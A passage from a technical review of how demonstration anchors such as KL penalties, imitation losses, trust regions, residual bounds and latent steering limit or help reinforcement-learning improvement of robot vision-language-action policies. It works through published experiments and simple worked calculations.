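The penalty appears only in the actor's loss. The critic learns from the reward alone, so the robot has no incentive to avoid states that will later require it to depart from the VLA. When a human operator takes over during practice, the operator's action replaces the VLA's proposal in the stored record. In those states, the penalty pulls the actor towards the operator's correction instead of the VLA's action.

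An actor that receives the proposal as input may learn just to copy it, because copying incurs zero penalty and, early in practice, the critic provides no reliable signal for doing anything else. Xu and colleagues prevent this with reference-action dropout, which replaces the proposal in the actor's input with zeros on a random half of the training examples. The actor must then produce a sensible chunk from the state alone, so it develops its own way of generating actions. After training, it always receives the proposal. Dropout doesn't change the penalty for departing from the proposal, but it makes the actor better able to depart once the critic scores another action higher. The team didn't test the method without dropout, so dropout's separate contribution is unknown.

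Besides the Ethernet and charger tasks, the robot practised driving a small screw and threading a zip tie. Practice focused on the short phase of each task that needed the most precision, and the team evaluated each policy on 50 episodes of that phase. On the Ethernet and charger tasks, where the VLA was already fairly reliable, the trained policy was about three times as fast. In the paper's comparison with other methods, the average number of steps on the Ethernet task fell by half. Reliability improved more on the harder tasks, where success on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%. Success rates were lower when the robot had to complete the whole task from its home position, but they still improved on the two harder tasks.

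Xu and colleagues removed four parts of the method in turn on the Ethernet task:

| Part removed | Result on the Ethernet task |
|---|---|
| Proposal penalty ($w = 0$) | Largest single drop in performance |
| Action chunks (one control step at a time) | Could not reliably match the VLA |
| RL token (replaced with a standard image encoder) | Half as many successes per unit of time |
| Proposal as an input to the actor | Same final performance, but slower learning and more failures on the way |

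Without the penalty, the actor had only the critic to guide its search over 140 numbers per chunk, so the penalty was valuable here. But the test compared a weight of zero with only one positive weight. It doesn't show whether a larger weight would have slowed the robot or whether a smaller one would have let it go even faster.

The penalty still allowed the trained policy to outperform the demonstrators. Half of its Ethernet insertions were faster than every human demonstration. The VLA often probed for the port, whereas the trained policy usually inserted the connector in one fluid motion. When it missed, it kept pressing and wiggled the connector until it slid in, a behaviour that appeared in no demonstration. A squared-distance penalty is small for a small wiggle, even if the VLA would never propose one.

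Operators could intervene during practice, but a comparison with DAgger suggests that these interventions don't explain RL Token's speed. In DAgger, engineers add the operators' corrections to the demonstrations and repeat the cloning. Xu and colleagues gave DAgger the same interventions, and it matched RL Token's success rate on the Ethernet task but gained much less speed, since it can only imitate the pace of the people who supplied the data.

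Latent steering also matched the success rate but gained less speed. It trains a policy to choose the random noise fed into the frozen VLA, so the robot can perform only actions the VLA can generate. Xu and colleagues attribute both its stability and its smaller improvement to this tight constraint. When the base policy already succeeds at a task, comparing only success rates misses this drawback of a tight anchor, and the three methods here would look about equal.

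Two other methods, which choose actions one control step at a time, failed to learn the task. One of them, HIL-SERL, normally makes 10 decisions per second and keeps the robot's movements within a box. Here it had to make 50 decisions per second without the box, so its failure is weak evidence of how it performs under its usual conditions.

### An imitation loss in OpenVLA

Poyarkov and colleagues also tried an imitation loss in their OpenVLA experiment, with the same starting policy and fading schedule as for the KL penalty. They measured success after one million practice steps. The table gives success rates in percent, with the changed scenes grouped by whether the team altered the required actions, the instructions or the scene's appearance.

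| Policy | Familiar scenes | Changed actions | Changed language | Changed vision | Average over changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no practice | 82 | 46 | 60 | 74 | 62 |
| PPO started from the reference, no anchor | 87 | 51 | 69 | 78 | 69 |
| PPO with imitation loss | 91 | 74 | 73 | 74 | 74 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 93 | 79 | 76 | 76 | 77 |

Poyarkov and colleagues suggest two reasons for the KL penalty's small advantage. Cloning a fixed dataset may tie the policy more strongly to the demonstrations, which would make it harder for the policy to benefit from practice in states that differ from them. The reference policy's full distribution over actions may also carry more information than a single demonstrated action.

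The suggestion about a stronger tie is doubtful. An imitation loss acts only on demonstrated states, so in other states it should constrain the policy less than the KL penalty does. The KL penalty may have helped by guiding the policy in states missing from the demonstrations. The two anchors differ most, by five points, in scenes that change the required actions, where the robot is likely to leave the demonstrated path. The idea about richer information is more plausible, because a single recorded action is a noisy sample of what the demonstrator might have done.

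The gap may be due to chance or tuning. Each evaluation in familiar scenes used 64 episodes, so the two-point gap there is well within chance variation. The three-point gap in changed scenes rests on many more episodes but only one or two training runs per method. Poyarkov and colleagues reported a sweep only for the KL weight, so a different BC weight might have closed the gap.

The difference from PPO without an anchor is larger. That policy started from the stronger reference policy, which helped in familiar scenes, but practice raised its success with changed actions only from 46% to 51%. The anchored policies started weaker but reached 74% and 79%. Poyarkov and colleagues suspect that a policy fitted closely to demonstrations becomes harder for reinforcement learning to change. If so, lowering the BC weight during practice won't remove all of the demonstrators' influence, because some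 of it remains in the starting network.

### Practising in simulation, imitating in reality

An imitation loss can serve a different purpose when the robot practises in simulation. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) improved a VLA on simulated tasks with reinforcement learning while training it on real demonstrations with an imitation loss. The imitation loss served mainly to keep the policy working with real camera images.

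For each of four tabletop tasks, the team collected 20 to 50 real demonstrations and generated 1,000 simulated ones. They first trained the policy to imitate both sets, then had it practise in simulation while applying the imitation loss to the real set. The table gives average success rates in percent on a real robot arm for OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, a VLA from Physical Intelligence.

| Training | OpenVLA | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
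|---|---|---|
| Cloning real demonstrations | 9.1 | 26.7 |
| Cloning real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0 | 45.9 |
| Adding simulated practice with the imitation loss | 64.0 | 66.1 |

With $\pi_{0.5}$, drawer opening improved the most, from 10% to 65% after simulated practice. In a separate pick-and-place test, removing the imitation loss during practice substantially reduced real-world success. Without any real demonstrations in either stage, success was 6.3%, compared with 81.3% for the full method. These figures come from one trained policy per condition and two evaluation sessions, with as few as ten trials per task in each session, so small differences are unreliable.

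Shi and colleagues also varied the BC weight on the pick-and-place and drawer tasks, and practice improved on the cloned policy at every positive weight they tried. This is probably because the two losses rarely conflict on the same input. The reward changes the policy's actions on simulated images, while the imitation loss constrains them on real ones. Any improvement reaches the real robot through features the network uses for both kinds of image.

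The arrangement may still preserve the operators' faults on the real robot. On real images from the demonstrated path, the policy is directly trained only to copy the operator's actions at the operator's pace. Shi and colleagues measured success but not speed, so a policy that learned to open the drawer quickly in simulation but still opened it slowly in reality would have received a perfect score.

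## Do limits on step size or action edits also cap improvement?

KL penalties and BC losses discourage a policy from moving away from the demonstrations but don't prevent it. Engineers can also set firmer limits on how far one update moves the policy, how much a correction changes each action, or which actions a frozen policy can produce. The two limits on actions stay fixed throughout practice, but the limit on updates is measured from the current policy, so it moves as the policy changes.

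### Small steps that add up

TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), an algorithm from 2015, limits each update explicitly. The robot first practises with its current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The algorithm then estimates the advantage $A$ of each action, which is how much better that action is than the policy's average in the same state. The next policy is the solution to

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\rho A\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)\big] \le \delta, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}.$$

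The advantages come from the old policy's experience, so they become less reliable as the new policy moves away from the old one. The limit $\delta$ keeps each update small enough that the advantages are still roughly right.

PPO replaces the constraint with clipping. In the form that *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses for VLAs, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\Big].$$

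Clipping doesn't guarantee that the ratio stays within this range, because actions share the network's parameters and updates for other actions can push the ratio outside it.

To see how far repeated updates can take the policy, suppose that it is Gaussian with a fixed spread $\sigma$. An update of $\delta$ nats can move its average action by $\sigma\sqrt{2\delta}$. After $K$ updates in the same direction, the average has moved $K$ times as far, and since KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, the policy is

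$$K^2\delta$$

nats from where it started. A hundred updates of 0.001 nats can therefore take the policy 10 nats from the base policy. That is about as far as the reaching arm in Gong and colleagues' experiment had moved from its clone when it learned to arrive in three steps instead of 43.

If each update instead went left or right at random, the expected divergence after a hundred updates would be only $K\delta$, or 0.1 nats. Errors in the estimated advantages tend to cancel in this way. A fault that all operators share pushes the updates consistently in one direction, so small steps can remove it completely. The trust region doesn't pull the policy back towards the demonstrators' behaviour, so the policy stops moving only when further change would no longer increase the reward.

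TRPO and PPO treat rare actions differently. Suppose a policy has two options and chooses the better one 0.1% of the time. TRPO with a KL limit of 0.001 nats allows one update to roughly triple that probability, whereas PPO with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ stops encouraging the increase once the probability reaches 0.12%. The usual clipping range is therefore fairly restrictive for behaviour that an imperfect demonstrator rarely showed.

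The same $\epsilon$ can also be much stricter for one robot than for another. *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* computes the ratio for a whole chunk of actions. If a chunk contains 140 independently sampled numbers, making each one 0.13% more probable raises the chunk's probability by 20%. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) raises the ratio to a power before using it, and describes this as crucial for preventing immediate collapse. Clipping ranges from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

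### When robot time runs out

A speed limit becomes a ceiling when practice has to stop. If the robot can make $N$ attempts and each update needs $n$ of them, its average action can move at most

$$\frac{N}{n}\,\sigma\sqrt{2\delta}.$$

Suppose a robot grasps 4 cm from the right place with a spread of 1 cm. With a limit of 0.001 nats per update, it needs 90 updates to correct the error. At 20 attempts per update and 30 seconds per attempt, that takes 15 hours. After five hours, the robot has made 30 updates and still misses by 2.7 cm, even if every update went in the right direction.

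Raising the limit to 0.01 nats makes each step about three times as long, so 29 updates are enough, but the advantage estimates may be wrong that far from the old policy. A narrower policy also takes shorter steps. With a spread of 0.2 cm and the original limit, the same correction needs 448 updates, or about 75 hours. Under a trust region, consistent demonstrations therefore slow the correction of a shared fault but don't prevent it.

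Real robots often practise for much less time than this. Ankile and colleagues trained their humanoid for 134 episodes on one task and 343 on another. At 20 episodes per update, that would allow 6 and 17 updates. They avoided this limit by using an off-policy algorithm, which learns repeatedly from stored data. On a simulated box-closing task, it converged in 200,000 control steps, compared with 40 million for a PPO-based method. At 20 steps per second, that is 2.8 hours of robot time compared with 23 days. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step size, because PPO also discards its data after each round of updates.

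### The PPO baseline in the π*0.6 report

In $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (2025), Physical Intelligence compares PPO with its own method for improving a VLA through practice. Real two-armed robots folded T-shirts and shorts, and every method learned from the same recorded data. The team needed a small trust-region setting of 0.01 to keep PPO stable, and with that setting the policy struggled to improve on a version fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

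Ordinary clipping had failed to hold the part of the VLA that generates continuous actions within a trust region. The team therefore used SPO (simple policy optimisation), which replaces clipping with a penalty:

$$\rho A - \frac{|A|}{2\epsilon}(\rho-1)^2.$$

For a good action, this expression is highest at $\rho = 1+\epsilon$, so raising the ratio further lowers the objective instead of leaving it flat. For a bad action, the best ratio is $1-\epsilon$. If the reported 0.01 is $\epsilon$, each action's probability should change by only about 1%.

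Such small changes could still add up if the policy they were measured from was updated often. But collecting robot data is slow, so the team could not gather new data every few training steps. They instead measured the ratio from a policy that stayed fixed through many steps, so the trust region probably acted much like a permanent anchor. If every ratio stayed within 1% of 1, the KL divergence from that policy could not exceed about 0.00005 nats. For a Gaussian policy, that corresponds to moving the average action by 1% of its standard deviation.

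This is a plausible reason for PPO's poor result, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The report gives no results for other trust-region settings, and its version of PPO approximated the action probabilities. A second baseline, advantage-weighted regression, imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to the better ones. It has no such limit on the ratio, yet it also fell far short of Physical Intelligence's own method and produced slower motions. Learning well from old data may simply have been difficult for both baselines.

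### SimpleVLA-RL

In simulation, new attempts are easy to collect, and the limit can be re-centred on the latest policy after every round. *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a variant of OpenVLA with GRPO, which makes several attempts from the same starting state and scores each one against the group's average. GRPO normally clips updates relative to the previous policy and adds a KL penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy. *SimpleVLA-RL* removed the KL penalty, partly to save memory and partly because the penalty might discourage new behaviour.

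They made three other changes to encourage exploration:

- They raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8.
- They sampled actions more randomly, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.6.
- They discarded groups of attempts that all succeeded or all failed, since these provide no comparison to learn from.

The team tested these three changes separately on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated tasks with many steps. The wider clipping range improved success by about 10 percentage points, and each of the other changes by about 15. The clipping result is the most direct evidence here that a trust region can limit how much a VLA improves within a practical amount of training. But the test compared only two clipping ranges and doesn't show whether the narrower one would have reached the same success rate with more training.

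Simple arithmetic suggests that a wider limit might let training reach the same policy in fewer updates. If each update raises an action's probability by the full 20% of its current value, going from 0.1% to 50% takes 35 updates. With a 28% limit, it takes 26.

With all of Li, Zuo and colleagues' changes in place, the average success rate on LIBERO rose from 91.0% to 99.1%, and from 48.9% to 96.9% when the base policy had been trained on only one demonstration per task. They did not test the removal of the KL penalty separately, so these results show that a VLA can improve greatly without the penalty, but not how much of the improvement it would have prevented.

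The trained policy also used a strategy that was missing from the demonstrations. In one task, the robot had to move a can next to a pot, and every demonstration showed it grasping the can, carrying it and putting it down. After practice, the robot pushed the can into place instead. It learned a similar shortcut when placing one object beside another. Pushing may have begun as failed grasps that slid the object to the right place. If the base policy does this once in 1,000 attempts, making it routine requires a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from that policy, which a penalty on the divergence would have discouraged.

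The reward depended only on whether the object reached its target, so pushing it earned as much as carrying it. Whether pushing is an improvement depends on what the designers want. It may be quicker for an empty can but a poor choice for an open, full one.

Without a KL penalty, improvement still depended strongly on the base policy. The next table gives average success rates in percent on five simulated two-armed tasks, with base policies trained on different numbers of demonstrations.

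| Demonstrations per task | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 7.3 | 25.4 |
| 1,000 | 28.2 | 50.4 |

A trust region may not limit how far a policy can eventually improve, but the robot still needs occasional successes to learn from. The policy with no demonstrations never succeeded, so it learned nothing from practice. On the task of picking up two bottles, the policy with 100 demonstrations improved only from 1.2% to 4.3%, while the one with 1,000 improved from 29.7% to 68.3%.

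Evidence conflicts on a different restriction, freezing part of the network. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* reports that freezing the vision-language part significantly lowered the performance that training reached, and that success often fell towards zero in long runs. Chen and colleagues froze the same part of their VLA and still reached 98% on LIBERO. How much freezing hurts may depend on whether the frozen vision system already distinguishes the situations that call for different actions.

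### Bounds on corrections

In residual reinforcement learning, the bound on corrections to the frozen base policy is fixed. *Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024) tested this design on eight simulated tasks. Using measurements of joint and object positions, it raised the base policies to near-perfect success, including one that had succeeded only 15% of the time at inserting a peg with 3 mm of clearance.

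The team varied the bound on two tasks. If the bound was too small, final success could suffer however long the robot trained. If it was too large, the robot explored more wildly and learned slowly. In between, a wide range of bounds eventually gave similar success rates: 0.1 to 0.5 for pushing a chair and 0.03 to 0.1 for stacking cubes, in each task's own action units.

The wide range is encouraging, but the experiments did little to test whether bounded adjustments can correct a demonstrator's systematic fault. A motion-planning program supplied the cube demonstrations, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning supplied the chair demonstrations. The base policies failed because small errors accumulated or because the chairs were unfamiliar. Yuan and colleagues expected small adjustments to fix such failures and usually set the bound close to the size of the demonstrated actions. Correcting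 a grasp that was consistently wrong by more than the bound would have been a harder test.

The bound also helped learning. Residual training without the bound or a schedule that introduces corrections gradually improved only three of the six tasks with a diffusion base policy, and did poorly with a transformer base policy. On the two tasks where the team tried different bounds, it also tested every combination of the components and found that both the bound and the schedule helped.

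Ankile and colleagues tested their residual method, ResFiT, on a real humanoid with two five-fingered hands. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | Practice | Base policy | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a woolly ball in a tote | 134 episodes, about 15 minutes | 14 | 64 |
| Hand a package from one hand to the other | 343 episodes, about 76 minutes | 23 | 64 |

To reduce bias, the evaluators ran both policies from matching starting positions without knowing which was which. The base policy for the ball had learned from about 1,000 demonstrations with four objects, and the team chose the ball as the object it handled worst. The policy mostly failed by hovering over the ball or missing the grasp, which a modest correction can fix.

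These gains show that a limit on edits can leave plenty of room for improvement when the base policy is nearly right. Ankile and colleagues didn't compare different sizes of correction, so we can't tell how much the limit reduced improvement. The remaining failures could be due to the limit or the short practice. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot discover fundamentally different strategies while remaining stable. They also report that policies trained without the base policy became faster but too aggressive for a real robot, so the restriction had a practical benefit.

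### Choosing the noise

With latent steering, the robot learns to choose the noise fed into a frozen diffusion policy. In some diffusion policies, the action depends only on the state $s$ and this initial noise $w$:

$$a = \Phi(s,w).$$

DSRL, a latent-steering method, uses a small policy to choose the noise value $w$, which the robot normally draws at random. If one value makes the robot steer left around an obstacle and another makes it steer right, the small policy can learn to pick the better side every time.

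Latent steering can concentrate the robot's behaviour on an action that the base policy rarely samples, without any KL penalty. But it can't produce an action that no noise value generates. A Gaussian policy $\Phi(s,w) = \mu_0 + \sigma w$ can in principle reach any action if $w$ is large enough, but values beyond about 3 are so rare during cloning that the network's response to them is unreliable. A narrow base policy therefore leaves only a small range of actions to choose from. This fits latent steering's smaller gain in speed in the RL Token experiment.

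Poor search over noise values can limit improvement further. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Diffusion Policy Fine Tuning with Latent Noise Representation Bridging*, explain that several noise values may produce the same action, while similar values may produce very different actions. A critic that rates actions therefore doesn't translate easily into one that rates noise. They connect the two through a shared representation, and report performance up to two or three times higher on some control tasks. Their method helps the robot find the best action the frozen policy can produce, but doesn't expand the set of actions available.

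### A grasp that is 4 cm off

The three limits leave different amounts of a demonstrator's error uncorrected. Suppose a badly placed camera made every operator close the gripper 4 cm left of a mug's handle. The base policy copies this error with Gaussian scatter, and its actions set the grasp position directly. The table shows the smallest error that can remain under each limit if the learning algorithm always moves in the right direction.

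| Limit | Error left, spread of 1 cm | Error left, spread of 0.2 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust region of 0.001 nats, 30 updates | 2.7 cm | 3.7 cm |
| Trust region of 0.001 nats, 90 updates | 0 cm | 3.2 cm |
| Correction of at most 1 cm, any amount of practice | 3 cm | 3 cm |
| Latent steering with noise between −3 and 3, any amount of practice | 1 cm | 3.4 cm |

More practice helps only under the trust region. The bound on corrections is the only limit that doesn't depend on how consistent the operators were, so an engineer who knows the likely size of the fault can set the bound large enough to correct it. Latent steering works well when the operators' demonstrations varied, but poorly when they all made the same mistake.

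These figures are optimistic because they assume the robot knows which way to move. If a grasp works only within 1 cm of the handle, the base policy with a spread of 1 cm succeeds about once in 740 attempts. Over 600 attempts, enough for 30 updates, an unchanged policy would have a 44% chance of never succeeding. With a spread of 0.2 cm, the robot would practically never succeed. It would need a reward for getting closer, or a person to show it a better grasp.

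The bound on corrections is less strict when actions specify changes in position rather than positions. Yuan and colleagues' cube-stacking robot used such actions, so its corrections could add up within an episode. But the base policy may counteract them. If it closes a tenth of the remaining distance to its mistaken target at each step, a constant correction of 0.2 cm per step holds the gripper only 2 cm away from that target. Correcting the full 4 cm requires 0.4 cm per step.

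Engineers can also move the bound between rounds of practice by training a new base policy to reproduce the corrected behaviour. Ankile and colleagues suggest this as a way to allow larger corrections. With a 1 cm bound, four rounds could remove the 4 cm error. The bound would then limit the change in each round, like a trust region, but would no longer keep the robot's behaviour close to the original demonstrations.

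## When should the anchor be loosened or replaced?

A frozen reference policy stays the same while the policy in training improves. An anchor weight that suited the first hour of practice may therefore be too high by the tenth. Engineers can lower the weight over time or replace the reference with a better policy. Either way, they need some sign that the robot now performs better than its demonstrators.

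### Loosening by the clock

The simplest schedules depend only on how long training has run. In DAPG, the 2017 method for simulated five-fingered hands, Rajeswaran and colleagues multiply the imitation term by

$$w_k = \lambda_0\,\lambda_1^{\,k}\,\max A, \qquad \lambda_0 = 0.1,\quad \lambda_1 = 0.95,$$

where $k$ counts training iterations and $\max A$ is the largest advantage among the actions the robot has just tried. The factor $\lambda_1^k$ halves about every 13.5 iterations. Scaling by the advantage also makes the balance between the two terms independent of the reward's units.

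The reasoning behind the decay is that demonstrated actions are at first at least as good as the policy's own, but once the policy performs about as well as the demonstrations, the imitation term only biases it. The formula doesn't measure whether the policy has reached that point. DAPG's policies reached 90% success on the four hand tasks after 30 to 55 iterations, when $\lambda_1^k$ was still between 21% and 6% of its starting value, so the demonstrations still had some influence. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that DAPG's policies outperformed the demonstrations in simulation while keeping their style.

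Loosening the anchor too early can waste useful demonstrations. In the hammering task, the cloned policy often picked up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. The recorded swings became useful only after practice had made the grasp reliable. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that performance wasn't very sensitive to either constant, so the exact timing probably mattered little on these tasks.

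Jena, Liu and Sycara (2020), in *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning*, compared decay with constant weights directly. They trained policies from scratch on the loss

$$\alpha_t L_{BC} + (1-\alpha_t)\,L_{RL}, \qquad \alpha_t = \alpha_0^{\,t},$$

with $\alpha_t$ halving every ten iterations. On simulated walking, running and reaching tasks with a single demonstration, higher constant weights made learning faster but left the final policy worse. Decay gave both fast learning and the best final performance. However, the reward came from a network trained to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's. The experiment therefore shows how to imitate an expert more closely, not how to surpass a poor one.

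The hold-then-lower schedule that Poyarkov and colleagues used for OpenVLA has the formula

$$\alpha(t) = \begin{cases} \alpha_0, & t < t_1,\\[2pt] \alpha_0\left(1-\dfrac{t-t_1}{t_2-t_1}\right), & t_1 \le t < t_2,\\[4pt] 0, & t \ge t_2, \end{cases}$$

with $t_1 = 100{,}000$ and $t_2 = 300{,}000$ practice steps. Unlike exponential decay, this removes the penalty completely. They compared it with a constant weight, starting both at the best value they had found, 0.6. The table gives success rates in percent after one million steps.

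| KL weight | Familiar scenes | Changed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, removed by step 300,000 | 93 | 77 |
| 0.6 throughout | 86 | 75 |

This is only weak evidence that loosening improves the policy. In familiar scenes, seven points is a difference of only four or five episodes per evaluation, and there were again few training runs. The team also found no noticeable conflict between the gradients of the reward and the KL penalty, so the reference model may not have been limiting the policy much. Removing the penalty still saves computation, because the reference model no longer has to run alongside the policy.

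### Loosening by measured progress

A schedule can instead loosen the anchor only when there is evidence that the robot has learned something. Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *EaDex*, trained simulated pairs of robot hands to open a box, a waffle iron and a mixer. They recorded the demonstrations with a single depth camera and converted them for three types of robot hand. Recordings made this way are cheap but imprecise, so a policy that copies them too closely also copies tracking errors.

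The reward included two demonstration terms, one for matching the recorded hand motion and one for matching the corresponding commands. At each loosening event, the training program multiplied both weights by a constant $\kappa < 1$, down to a minimum:

$$w \leftarrow \max(w_{\min},\ \kappa w).$$

An event occurred only when four conditions held:

- Training had run for a minimum number of rounds.
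- Enough rounds had passed since the previous event.
- The average reward for making appropriate contact with the object, over a recent window of rounds, exceeded a threshold.
- The average episode length over the same window exceeded a threshold, a sign that the robot was no longer failing early.

The average success rate across the nine combinations of hand and object rose from 23.5% with fixed weights to 36.5% with this schedule. An attempt succeeded if the object stayed on its platform and opened by more than 45 degrees. This is the clearest evidence here for loosening the anchor when demonstrations are poor, because the two conditions differed only in how the weights were set and the team used three training seeds. The experiment didn't include a schedule based on time alone, so it doesn't show that contact is a better trigger than a timer.

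The schedule loosens the anchor when contact is stable, on the assumption that the robot then needs less guidance. But a robot could grip the lid correctly and still be unable to open it. The schedule also leaves some of the demonstrators' influence in place, because the contact reward comes from the demonstrations and keeps its full weight, and the task reward measures how closely the object follows a recorded motion. If that motion is slow, the trained robot will be slow too, however far the other weights fall.

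The team also tried the schedule on ARCTIC, a dataset with more accurate hand recordings. The tracking score for a ketchup bottle rose from 9.0 to 57.9, with a spread of 28, and scores for two other objects rose by 7 and 14 points. The baseline scores came from another group's paper, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gain.

Other adaptive schedules can tighten the anchor again if performance drops. Zhao, Boney and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Behavior Cloning Regularization for Stable Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, pretrained simulated walking and running robots on stored data with TD3+BC, then let them practise. During practice, they updated the BC weight by

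$$w \leftarrow w + K_P\,(R_{\text{avg}} - R_{\text{target}}) + K_D\,\max(0,\ R_{\text{avg}} - R_{\text{cur}}),$$

and kept it between 0 and 0.4. $R_{\text{cur}}$ is the latest episode's return, $R_{\text{avg}}$ is a moving average, and $R_{\text{target}}$ is an expert's return, scaled to 1. The first term lowers the weight while the robot is below expert level, and the second raises it when performance drops. With the published constants, $K_P = 0.00003$ and $K_D = 0.0001$, a robot averaging 0.5 has its anchor loosened at each update unless the latest episode falls more than 0.15 below the average.

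This rule reverses the reasoning behind DAPG. Rajeswaran and colleagues loosened the anchor because they expected the policy to have become good, whereas this rule loosens it fastest when the policy is far below expert level and has the most to gain from leaving the data. Either approach can make sense, because a robot trained on good demonstrations has learned behavior that needs protecting at first, while one trained on poor data has little to lose.

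The same paper illustrates this with Hopper, the one-legged runner. When the stored data came from a random policy, practising with a BC weight of zero worked well. When the data came from a partly trained policy, or a mixture of partly trained and expert policies, a weight of zero made performance collapse immediately. The adaptive rule avoided dramatic early collapses across twelve datasets, but the team also used a larger set of critics, which may explain part of the result.

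### Comparing with an unanchored learner

All of these schedules use indirect signs that the anchor has become harmful. Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *TGRL*, measured the harm by training a second policy on the reward alone. Their method requires the anchored policy to perform at least as well as the unanchored one:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi) + \alpha J_I(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_R(\pi) \ge J_R(\pi_R).$$

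$J_R$ is the expected return, $J_I$ measures how well the policy imitates a teacher, and $\pi_R$ is the unanchored policy. The standard way to enforce such a constraint is to add $\lambda\,(J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_R))$ to the objective, where $\lambda \ge 0$ is a multiplier that grows while the constraint is violated. Collecting terms shows that the policy then maximises

$$J_R(\pi) + \frac{\alpha}{1+\lambda}\,J_I(\pi),$$

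so the effective weight on imitation is $\alpha/(1+\lambda)$. After each round of training, the multiplier changes by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \mu\,\big[J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_R)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is a step size. (The paper's pseudocode has a plus sign here, which contradicts its own derivation.) If the unanchored policy is ahead, $\lambda$ rises and the anchor loosens. With $\alpha = 1$, the weight is 1 at $\lambda = 0$ and 0.25 at $\lambda = 3$. If the anchored policy moves ahead again, the anchor tightens.

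This rule doesn't depend on whether the learner has overtaken its teacher, which can be the wrong test. In one experiment, a simulated hand had to turn a pen using only touch, while its teacher knew the pen's exact position. The hand had to slide its fingers along the pen to locate it, which the teacher never needed to do. Pure imitation succeeded 54% of the time, reinforcement learning alone 47%, and TGRL 73%, still below the teacher's 78%. A schedule that loosened the anchor only after the learner overtook its teacher would never have loosened it, even though the learner had to depart from the teacher to do well.

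A policy trained with TGRL can also outperform a flawed teacher. In Lava Crossing, a grid maze that reinforcement learning alone never solved, a policy trained with a teacher that had an 80% success rate reached 97%, and one trained with a 40% teacher reached 65%. On the pen task, the effective weight started high and fell during training, and the final policy outperformed those trained with the constant weights the team tried.

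The comparison is informative only if the unanchored policy learns something. If it never succeeds, as would probably happen on the plug task, the anchored policy easily satisfies the constraint, $\lambda$ falls to zero, and the anchor stays at its tightest. Shenfeld and colleagues reduce this problem by letting both policies learn from a shared record of practice, which they found necessary for good performance. They also warn that if the best behaviour is far from the teacher's, a robot may have to get worse before it gets better. A rule that rewards imitation whenever imitation is ahead could then keep the robot near the teacher.

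On a real robot, TGRL would leave the robot without the anchor's protection half the time, because the unanchored policy collects half of the practice data. The method also needs a teacher that can supply an action in any state. Recorded human demonstrations can't do this, but a policy cloned from them could serve as the teacher.

### When loosening makes training worse

Removing the anchor abruptly can destroy a policy that already works. Poyarkov and colleagues cite Video PreTraining (2022), which trained a network to play Minecraft. During reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the network improved somewhat and then collapsed, which the researchers attributed to the loss of skills learned in pretraining.

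Jena and colleagues saw a similar failure when they cloned a policy and then trained it on their learned reward with no imitation term. On Hopper, the return was 14, compared with 3,036 for training on the learned reward from scratch and 3,554 for their decaying schedule. In a grid maze where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door, the cloned policy's performance dropped to zero and never recovered.

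Gradual loosening doesn't always help either. Gong and colleagues compared fixed and annealed KL weights on the four tasks from their sweep. The next table gives returns for the first three tasks and success rates in percent for attitude control, with the spread over five seeds. The last two rows show methods that change the reference policy.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reach | Attitude control |
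|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, no practice | 4,967 ± 37 | 1,673 ± 175 | −42.7 ± 1.3 | 17 ± 1 |
| Fixed weight | 6,690 ± 597 | 2,642 ± 207 | −10.4 ± 1.9 | 38 ± 2 |
| Annealed weight | 6,850 ± 679 | 2,587 ± 277 | −9.3 ± 2.5 | 30 ± 2 |
| Moving-average reference | 6,955 ± 607 | 2,656 ± 223 | −7.4 ± 2.1 | 32 ± 1 |
| Repeated cloning (IRPO) | 7,678 ± 61 | 3,045 ± 49 | −5.3 ± 0.4 | 54 ± 1 |

Annealing the weight worked better than keeping it fixed on HalfCheetah and Reach, and worse on Hopper and attitude control. Only the difference on attitude control is larger than the spread between seeds. Gong and colleagues suggest that a changing objective slows convergence.

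The sweep results point to another possible explanation. On attitude control, the fixed weight of 0.001 was already the best constant value, and annealing from there would lower it into the range where training fails. On HalfCheetah and Reach, the fixed weight of 0.1 was too high, so loosening it helped a little. Reach improved much more with a constant weight of 0.01, which gave a return of −2.9. An engineer should therefore search for a good constant weight before crediting a schedule with an improvement.

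### Moving the reference policy

Another way to loosen an anchor is to keep its weight and let the reference follow the learner. *PROTO* (2023) penalises KL divergence from the policy produced by the previous iteration, which works like a trust region. Gong and colleagues tested a smoother version, in which the reference is an exponential moving average:

$$\pi_0 \leftarrow c\,\pi_0 + (1-c)\,\pi, \qquad 0 \le c \le 1.$$

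With $c$ close to 1, the reference trails far behind the policy, and at $c = 1$ it is frozen.

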